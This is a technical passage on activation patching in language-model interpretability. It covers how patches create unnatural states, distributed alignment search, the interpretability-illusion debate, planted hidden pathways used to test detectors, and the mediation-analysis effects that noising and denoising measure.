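Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use some simple geometry to show how natural parts can make an unnatural whole. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and that the natural activations for some class of prompts fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two natural activations:

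source = c + (u₁, u₂)

target = c + (v₁, v₂)

A patch that copies the first number from the source and keeps the second number from the target gives c + (u₁, v₂), whose distance from the centre is

√(u₁² + v₂²)

Suppose the source is at the far right of the disc, so that u = (r, 0), and the target is at the top, so that v = (0, r). The patched activation is c + (r, r), which is r√2, or about 1.41r, from c. It is well outside the disc, although each of its two coordinates comes from a natural activation.

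Most swaps in this example are less extreme. If both points are drawn at random from the whole disc, the patched point lands outside it only about 9% of the time. If natural activations instead lie on a thin ring at radius r, almost every patched point misses the ring, and about half land outside it and half in the hole. So how often patching produces unnatural states depends heavily on the shape of the natural distribution.

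Grant and colleagues also prove a general result about patch-closed sets of activations, in which swapping any coordinates between any two members always gives another member. Given any list of coordinate values that each occur somewhere in such a set, we can build the list by starting with a member that has the first value, patching in the second value from a member that has it, and so on. Each patch gives another member, so the finished list is in the set. A set is therefore patch-closed only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. This is positivity, with coordinates in place of treatments and covariates. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet the condition.

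Whether swaps are safe can therefore depend on the choice of axes. A square standing on one corner isn't safe for swaps along the horizontal and vertical axes, but it becomes safe if the researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees. A disc stays unsafe however the axes are turned, because it looks the same from every angle.

The theorem guarantees that, for any other convex shape, some swap will produce a state outside it if the researcher tries enough pairs. It does not show how far outside the shape typical patches fall in a real model.

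### How far real patches stray

To find out, Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods on language models:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between a component's average activations under two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rebuild an activation from a few of their learned directions. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
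- **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) learns a new set of axes for the activation, so that some of them carry a chosen variable, and swaps only those coordinates between two runs. They repeated a published experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters and compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the shortest average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to match another cloud. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. All three methods produced activations further from the natural distribution than the baseline, even though such methods often change the model's answers as intended.

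This is good evidence that divergence is common, but it may understate how common. The comparison covers only the activation where the researchers intervened, not whether it fits with activations elsewhere in the model. An activation copied whole from another prompt would look natural by this measure but could still conflict with the model's other activations. Some published experiments also make much larger changes than these. Grant and colleagues mention one that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

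Divergence isn't always necessary to get the intended answer. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone reduced the divergence along the relevant axes from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. As in the epidemiologists' remedy, the researcher picks an intervention that stays closer to the available data. Whether the remaining divergence matters depends on the claim, since some departures are harmless and others activate computation that the model doesn't normally use.

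### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests explanations of a model by replacing activations with ones drawn at random from other prompts, which makes it a kind of stochastic intervention. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which components matter and what each represents. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and measures how well the model still performs.

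For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the procedure is:

1. Replace A's activation with its activation on a random input whose first number also exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
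2. Replace B's activation with its activation on another random input whose second number exceeds 3.
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any random input.
4. Compute D from these three activations and let the model give its answer.

In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output and repeats these replacements at every level. If the model still performs well over many random draws, the hypothesis passes the test.

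Redwood Research prefer drawing a component's activations at random from other prompts to zero and mean ablation, which they say take the model off distribution in an "unprincipled manner" and remove the normal variation in those activations. A random draw keeps that variation and breaks only its connection with the current prompt, so it is well suited to testing the claim that a component carries no relevant information.

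Resampling guarantees marginal support for an activation copied directly from another input, but not conditional or joint support. In the example, A, B and C come from three different inputs, and perhaps no single input would produce all three activations. D's activation may not have marginal support either, because D computes it from this mixture. However, the method uses the same random input for all the irrelevant components that feed into one place, so their activations remain compatible with each other.

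In the bracket example, suppose the model predicts a closing bracket only if A is above 0 and B is 1. On ordinary code these conditions always agree, so someone could predict the model's output perfectly from A alone. If the hypothesis is that B doesn't matter, causal scrubbing will sometimes set B to 0 while A is 2, and the model will wrongly stop predicting the bracket. The drop in performance shows that the model reads B, but not that A alone is a poor guide to the model's behaviour on ordinary code.

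A researcher could avoid such conflicts by choosing donor prompts that match the original more closely. But closer matching also reduces the donor distance, and patching from a perfectly matched prompt would reveal nothing.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Redwood Research acknowledge that causal scrubbing cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

### How much to swap

No single intervention is the natural one to use, so Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating the distribution of interventions with every score. One experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then made a simplified version that kept the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. To compare the two, Asiaee replaced some of those units' activations with their values on another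 image, made the corresponding replacements in the simplified network, and counted how often both networks gave the same answer.

The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A 10% chance changes about 26 of the 256 units, so most of the state still comes from one image. At 50%, the state is an even mixture of two images, perhaps half a 3 and half a 7, which is probably unlike anything the network normally encounters. The more unnatural mixture may explain the lower score, but so may the larger number of changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

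Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects, just as the effect of sleeping 10% more differs from the effect of sleeping 11 hours. Asiaee suggests reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, which lets readers see whether a claim holds only for small changes.

### Is a deterministic network a proper causal model?

Some critics think determinism creates a more basic problem. They argue that structural causal models, the kind Pearl uses, need random influences from outside the model, and that a network's computation has none. On this view, a network isn't a well-formed causal model unless the theory is extended, for example by adding constraints, as *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) does.

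Asiaee's way of writing down a network answers this objection. For a network with two hidden layers, the equations are

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X comes from outside the model, and it is random because the researcher draws it from a collection of inputs. Everything after that is deterministic, so the network is an ordinary causal model. Beckers and colleagues explain that in a standard model without loops, the outside variables determine the value of every other variable. Randomness in such a model is uncertainty about the outside variables, and a network's only outside variable is X.

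The critics are right that a network is unusual in that all its randomness enters through the prompt. In a typical model of smoking and health, separate outside influences affect each variable, so two people with the same upbringing may differ in whether they smoke, and researchers can learn from the difference. In a network, nothing varies once the prompt is fixed, so observing ordinary runs can't show what would happen if one activation changed by itself. This is a good reason to use patching.

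Causal models with constraints solve a different problem, which arises when variables overlap in meaning. In a standard model that includes LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, a researcher could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a list of permitted combinations of values and discard any solution that isn't on it.

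Models with constraints also need a new operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. Suppose a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the conversion formula as a constraint, and an equation sets the Celsius variable to 35 based on the weather. If a researcher sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and leaves the Celsius equation in place, the model has no solution, because 104°F is 40°C, not 35°C. If she also disconnects the Celsius equation, the constraint sets the Celsius variable to 40.

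This could be useful for networks when a researcher describes the same activity in two ways, such as by the outputs of the three Name Mover Heads and by their sum. She can't change the sum while keeping all three outputs fixed. If she specifies only the sum, she hasn't specified how to divide it among the heads, just as specifying total cholesterol doesn't specify how much is LDL and how much is HDL.

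Constraints would be a poor way to exclude unnatural states, however. If they permitted only the pairs of prompts and activations that occur in ordinary runs, any patch that changed an activation on a fixed prompt would have no solution. In Beckers and colleagues' system, any claim about what must happen after such an intervention is automatically true, so it would be true both that the patched model answers "Mary" and that it answers "John", even though the actual program gives only one answer. Setting total cholesterol to 180 when its parts add up to 190 is a contradiction, whereas setting B to 0 while A is 2 is possible but never happens when the code runs normally.

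## When an unnatural state misleads

A patched network can be in a state that no prompt would produce and still give an informative result. Whatever is unnatural about the state does no harm if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But if it triggers computation that those layers never perform on ordinary text, the model may give exactly the answer that a hypothesis predicts even though the hypothesis is false.

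### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. The null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding one of these vectors to h changes the activation but not the product, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. For example, if a layer computes h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ leaves the sum unchanged.

Grant and colleagues extend this idea from one matrix to everything the model computes after the patch. Write ψ for that computation and X for a set of activations. The behavioural null space is

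N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Some changes to an activation leave the output the same. Grant and colleagues argue that a departure from the natural distribution is harmless to many claims if it is one of these changes. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a number b, and b is normally large whenever another number a is large. Copying a small positive b into a run with a large a creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

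Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output when a patch activates it. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sums the outputs of three units and predicts "class A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. They use mean-difference patching to turn a class B state into a class A state.

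| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to class A. In the second B state, the patch activates unit 1, as the first A state does. In the first B state, it activates unit 3, which no natural state activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes and miss this difference.

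Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states and checking whether the effect survives. For the first B state, the total falls to 0 and the answer is no longer class A, which they take to confirm that the patch relied on unit 3. But the correction also reduces the second B state's total to 0, even though its patch used only unit 1. Losing the effect is a warning sign of a hidden pathway, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

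A hidden pathway may also change the network's behaviour in contexts that the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, class C, to their network, and a number from the context that raises C's score. In ordinary runs the network answers C only if this number is above 1.25, but when a patch activates unit 3, the threshold falls to 0.75. When the number is below 0.75, the patch seems to turn B into A as intended. When the number is 1, the patched network answers C, which it would not do in an ordinary run. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that nobody could test every context to rule it out.

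Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A vector in the null space of W has no effect on W's output, but it changes the individual products that W adds together, so it could mislead someone studying those products. A hidden pathway is no problem for an engineer who only wants a reliable way to change the model's answer, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who concludes that the model normally produces the answer the same way. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences could hold for every claim.

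### How distributed alignment search works

The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for a patch that works. The most common is DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. Models often spread a variable over many neurons that also do other things, so patching single neurons can miss it. DAS instead looks for one or a few directions that carry the variable.

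1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, and picks one of its variables. For the indirect-object task, the variable could be whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. She chooses an activation to patch and the number of directions, k, that the variable should occupy.
3. DAS rotates the activation, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones.
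4. For a pair of prompts, it copies k of the new coordinates from one run into the other, rotates back and lets the model finish.
5. It compares the model's answer with the answer the algorithm would give if only that variable had changed, and adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

With a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

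where v · h measures how far h extends along v. The patch changes that one quantity and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. The researcher then tests the learned direction on new pairs of prompts. The share of patches after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The 2023 experiments found directions that perfectly represented whether two inputs were equal. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of directions. However, the training in step 5 rewards the right answer however the model reaches it, so a direction that works through a hidden pathway can score as well as a genuine one. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model faithfully implements the proposed algorithm, although *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS, interprets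 it that way.

### A dormant pathway in three numbers

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

The natural explanation is that h₃ carries the input to the output. Nothing downstream uses h₁, so it is causally disconnected. The 
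component h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not. We can now patch from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component.

1. The two natural states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3).
2. They extend 1/√2 and 3/√2 along v, a difference of √2.
3. The patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to the first state.
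4. The patched state is (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The output is exactly what it would be if x were 3, although h₃ is still 1. The patch works because v combines the direction of h₁, which differs between the runs but can't affect the output, with that of h₂, which can affect the output but is the same in both runs. Patching along v uses the difference in h₁ to set h₂ to 1. Patching along either direction alone wouldn't change the output.

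Checking the size of the effect or the size of the patch would not catch this. Patching all three hidden numbers also gives an output of 3, so the direction's effect is no larger than that of the full patch. The patch along the direction, (1, 1, 0), is only half as long as the difference between the two natural states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that an edit of this kind is never longer than that difference, so a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the usual scale of the natural states.

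### Looking for the effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using pairs of indirect-object prompts that reverse the first two names. The signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers mostly encodes which position to avoid, so transferring it from the reversed prompt should make the model output "John" instead of "Mary". They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Both lie between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP.

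The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations at each position, and a matrix converts them into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Any direction in the hidden activations is the sum of a null part, which has no effect on the MLP's output, and a readable part. If a direction carries the signal, patching only its readable part should work about as well as patching all of it.

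| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answer becomes the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference for "Mary", but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its null part. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (No direction in the stream is invisible to every later layer, so its readable part here is the part that the Name Movers use to decide where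 to attend.)

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts had different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so finding a direction that works is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

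They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS learned directions in MLPs that changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the null part, and patching a whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain why ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention barely changes the answer once its null part is removed. An edit may create a new route to the answer instead of overwriting a stored fact. That's acceptable if the goal is to change the model's output, but a successful edit is then poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

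Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common. If one head writes a signal to the residual stream and a later head reads it, any MLP between them also receives the signal. The MLP's hidden activations therefore probably vary with the signal along some direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Another hidden direction can almost certainly produce the signal in the output, because the output matrix can write to any direction in the stream. Patching along a combination of the two directions makes the MLP appear to pass on the signal.

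### Illusion or ordinary geometry?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good representation will often have a large null part.

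They find that h₃, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, fails the readable-part test in the three-number network. The readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using it in the patching formula gives only 20% of the full effect. With x = 1 and a source of x = 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The 20% figure applies only if the readable part is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which gives the full effect. In this network, rescaling also gives the misleading direction its full effect, because the two directions then have the same readable part. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails here. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one and different directions usually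 have different readable parts.

There is also another way to describe the three-number network. Take the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 as two of its axes and h₃ as the third. The output is then

x − x + x

with one copy of the input coming from each axis. The patch changes the first copy from 1 to 3, giving 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. On this description, nothing was dormant: two active pathways normally cancel, and the patch changed only one of them. Wu and colleagues regard this as a legitimate description of the network, and Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in this example.

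Makelov and colleagues doubt that cancellation explains the results in GPT-2. Strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly very often, and the directions exist even in an MLP with random weights. If every such direction were meaningful, nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would be part of the circuit, but researchers usually find that few components matter for a task. Changing the axes to make the direction look natural would also require mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

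Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model behaves almost the same.

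That is a fair warning about the measure, but a fall of 46.7% cuts GPT-2's normal odds in favour of "Mary" from roughly 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts, and that the only algorithm it supports is "return the source prompt's answer". This is a good reason not to treat the direction as the model's representation of where landmarks are. It also supports the general warning that a patch can succeed without finding such a representation.

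The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They attribute the signal mainly to that layer's attention heads. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### Planting hidden pathways

It is hard to tell how much hidden pathways matter by studying ordinary models, because nobody knows which successful patches used one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

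In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Most configurations had 24 planted units in a layer after the patch. Each unit computes

a = max(0, u · z − b)

where z is the input to that layer's MLP, u is a chosen direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · z on any of the task's prompts. The units therefore never activate in ordinary runs, and the model's answers stay the same, but a patch that pushes z far enough along u activates them.

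There were four types of pathway:

- **Silent** pathways are new units that are inactive on every prompt.
- **Hijack** pathways add extra input to one of the model's existing neurons.
- **Distributed** pathways spread this extra input over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its usual range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

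After each patch, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and ran the model again. They labelled a patch a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when those units were on.

### Distance from natural activations

One way to look for bad patches is to measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation. They also tried local PCA, which fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural activations and measures the distance from that surface.

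They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway type. Across both tasks, neither scored above 0.62.

Scores well below 0.5 mean that patches that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distances were more useful for identifying pathway-driven results among all interventions, including failures, but researchers draw conclusions mostly from patches that succeed.

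Other measures at the patched activation were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patch as pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2 and its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this flag could miss many patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism and wrongly flag genuine successes.

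Grant and colleagues proposed a test that isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. This directly tests whether the unnatural part lies in the behavioural null space. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the test's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 and were below 0.5 for most in-range pathways.

### Clamping the later layers

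Liu and Chen's own test measures how much of the model's preference would remain if the neurons after the patch had to stay within their usual ranges.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Patch the model and note its answer and logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the patched run. If a later neuron leaves the range recorded for that answer, move it back to the edge of the range. Do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
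4. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped.

The Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

where the median is over ordinary prompts. The sign makes the numerator positive when clamping weakens whichever answer the patched model gave. Suppose the median is 4, and a patch produces a logit difference of 3 in favour of "she". If clamping reduces this to 2.8, HPC is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, and the answer barely depends on unusual activity. If clamping changes it to −2, HPC is 5 / 4 = 1.25, and the model switches back to "he".

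Harmless divergence in the null space scores zero because it leaves the later neurons unchanged. The test also doesn't require knowing in advance which patches are bad. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models and both tasks.

| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
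| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with a check on combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC worked well for the first three types of pathway in every model. Liu and Chen regard this as a sanity check, because these pathways push single neurons outside their ranges and clamping prevents that. For the silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching the planted units off.

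The in-range pathways are a harder test. Clamping keeps each value within its normal range, but 128 individually normal values can still form a combination that never occurs. HPC scored 0.94 for in-range pathways on GPT-2's verb task, but only 0.54 on its pronoun task and between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

Liu and Chen tried to fix this by first moving each later layer's activity towards nearby natural combinations. The score rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. For pronouns, it was still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where no detector did reliably better than chance.

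### Why a search finds hidden pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, it often learned to use them. On the pronoun task, with any of the first three types of pathway, the planted units supplied most of the preference in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17 to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, and 47 to 76% in Qwen. In-range pathways were less of a problem, perhaps because DAS found them harder to use.

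Liu and Chen also ran a restricted DAS that could not use the model's main natural signal, by excluding the 32 directions in which the activation varied most and the direction that DAS had learned in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, with the first three types of pathway, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted units. A researcher could easily mistake these successes for evidence of a second, independent representation of gender.

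These experiments show what a search can do when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but not how often one exists. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives some evidence from models without planted units. It trained alignment maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found spurious causal features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers maps without this restriction, which can align almost any network with any algorithm.

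### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also used HPC on the original models, and added the indirect-object task for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical ordinary logit difference. Among successful full, mean-difference and ordinary DAS patches, the average rate of suspicious successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

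Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. When Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction DAS had already learned, it succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B. None of those 2,232 successes was suspicious. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal occupies directions beyond the two excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that representations are widely distributed.

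In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All of them came from patches to the final token at layer 20. Full patches at the same token and layer produced no suspicious cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The suspicious patches worked through neurons that are active in ordinary runs, but drove them beyond their usual ranges.

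Liu and Chen call these patches candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Clamping can also overstate a patch's reliance on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping. Even so, a researcher should investigate these patches before using them as evidence about how Qwen chooses verbs.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of hidden pathway. With the same threshold, HPC detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the first three types of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. It also examines only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss pathways through attention heads or other positions. The results make it unlikely that ordinary patches on these tasks often depend on extreme activity in single MLP neurons, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations of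 activity.

### Keeping patches natural

One remedy is the term that Grant and colleagues added to DAS training to keep patched activations close to natural ones, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. If ĥ is the patched activation and h_CL is the average of natural activations with the intended variable values, the loss is

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual DAS loss.

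Besides reducing divergence, the loss may help DAS generalise. In artificial tasks, Grant and colleagues trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. A version of the new loss worked better than the usual one, and runs with less divergence tended to be more accurate on the new classes.

This method requires natural examples of the intended combination, which may be rare. Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts for the language model because the dataset contained so few. The loss also penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike. Liu and Chen's patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closer to natural activations, so reducing the distance at the patched activation may leave the worst cases in place. Grant and colleagues say that the method lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating them.

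Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the later layers. During DAS training, they measured how far the later MLP activations were from those in ordinary runs with the intended answer, and added this distance to the loss. On GPT-2's pronoun task, with the first three types of pathway, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's own mechanism.

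With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often on the pronoun task, but 92 to 100% of its remaining successes through these pathways still relied mainly on the planted units. A search that can't reach the genuine signal can therefore still appear to succeed, even with the penalty. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

It also helps to patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through it, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch, as happened with the layer 8 MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces whose values are nearly independent of each other, so that swaps are less likely to create unnatural states. However, patching the residual stream does not guarantee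 that the result can be trusted, since Liu and Chen did so in all their experiments and DAS still found the planted pathways.

Researchers can also compare a learned direction with simpler alternatives. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) counts only a learned subspace's advantage over controls such as a random subspace, then tests whether the learned subspace works on types of prompt absent from its training. This test would probably rule out a direction that merely fitted the training examples, but it could miss a hidden pathway that works on many kinds of prompt.

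## What quantity a patch measures

Even when a patch works only through mechanisms that the model normally uses, noising and denoising can give the same component very different scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by how much each one helps the model choose the right name. Head 9.6, one of the model's three Name Movers, came second by denoising and 142nd by noising. Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure different effects. Statisticians defined both effects years before anyone patched a language model, to study how a treatment acts through intermediate steps.

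### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through one intermediate variable, the mediator, from the effect that goes around it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer might ask whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches.

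A researcher could measure a controlled direct effect by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin and comparing outcomes with and without the drug. This wouldn't answer the manufacturer's question, because patients also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. To measure the natural direct effect, the researcher would make the same comparison but keep each patient's aspirin at the dose they would take without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, the researcher would withhold the drug but give each patient the dose of aspirin they would have taken if they had taken the drug.

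In a patching experiment, the prompt is the treatment and the patched component is the mediator. The component's bypass is everything that reaches the later layers by another route. Four runs are enough to calculate the effects. The numbers for head 9.9 are the same invented ones as before.

| Run | Component | Bypass | Symbol | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) | 3.5 |
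| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) | −3.5 |
| Denoised | clean | corrupted | Y(a′, M(a)) | −0.7 |
| Noised | corrupted | clean | Y(a, M(a′)) | 1.4 |

The effects are differences between these runs:

total effect (TE) = Y(a) − Y(a′) = 7

pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 2.8

pure direct effect (PDE) = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 4.9

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 2.1

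Denoising measures the PIE and noising measures the NIE. The PIE and PDE add up to 7.7, although the total effect is only 7. The missing term is the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3.5 + 0.7 − 1.4 − 3.5 = −0.7

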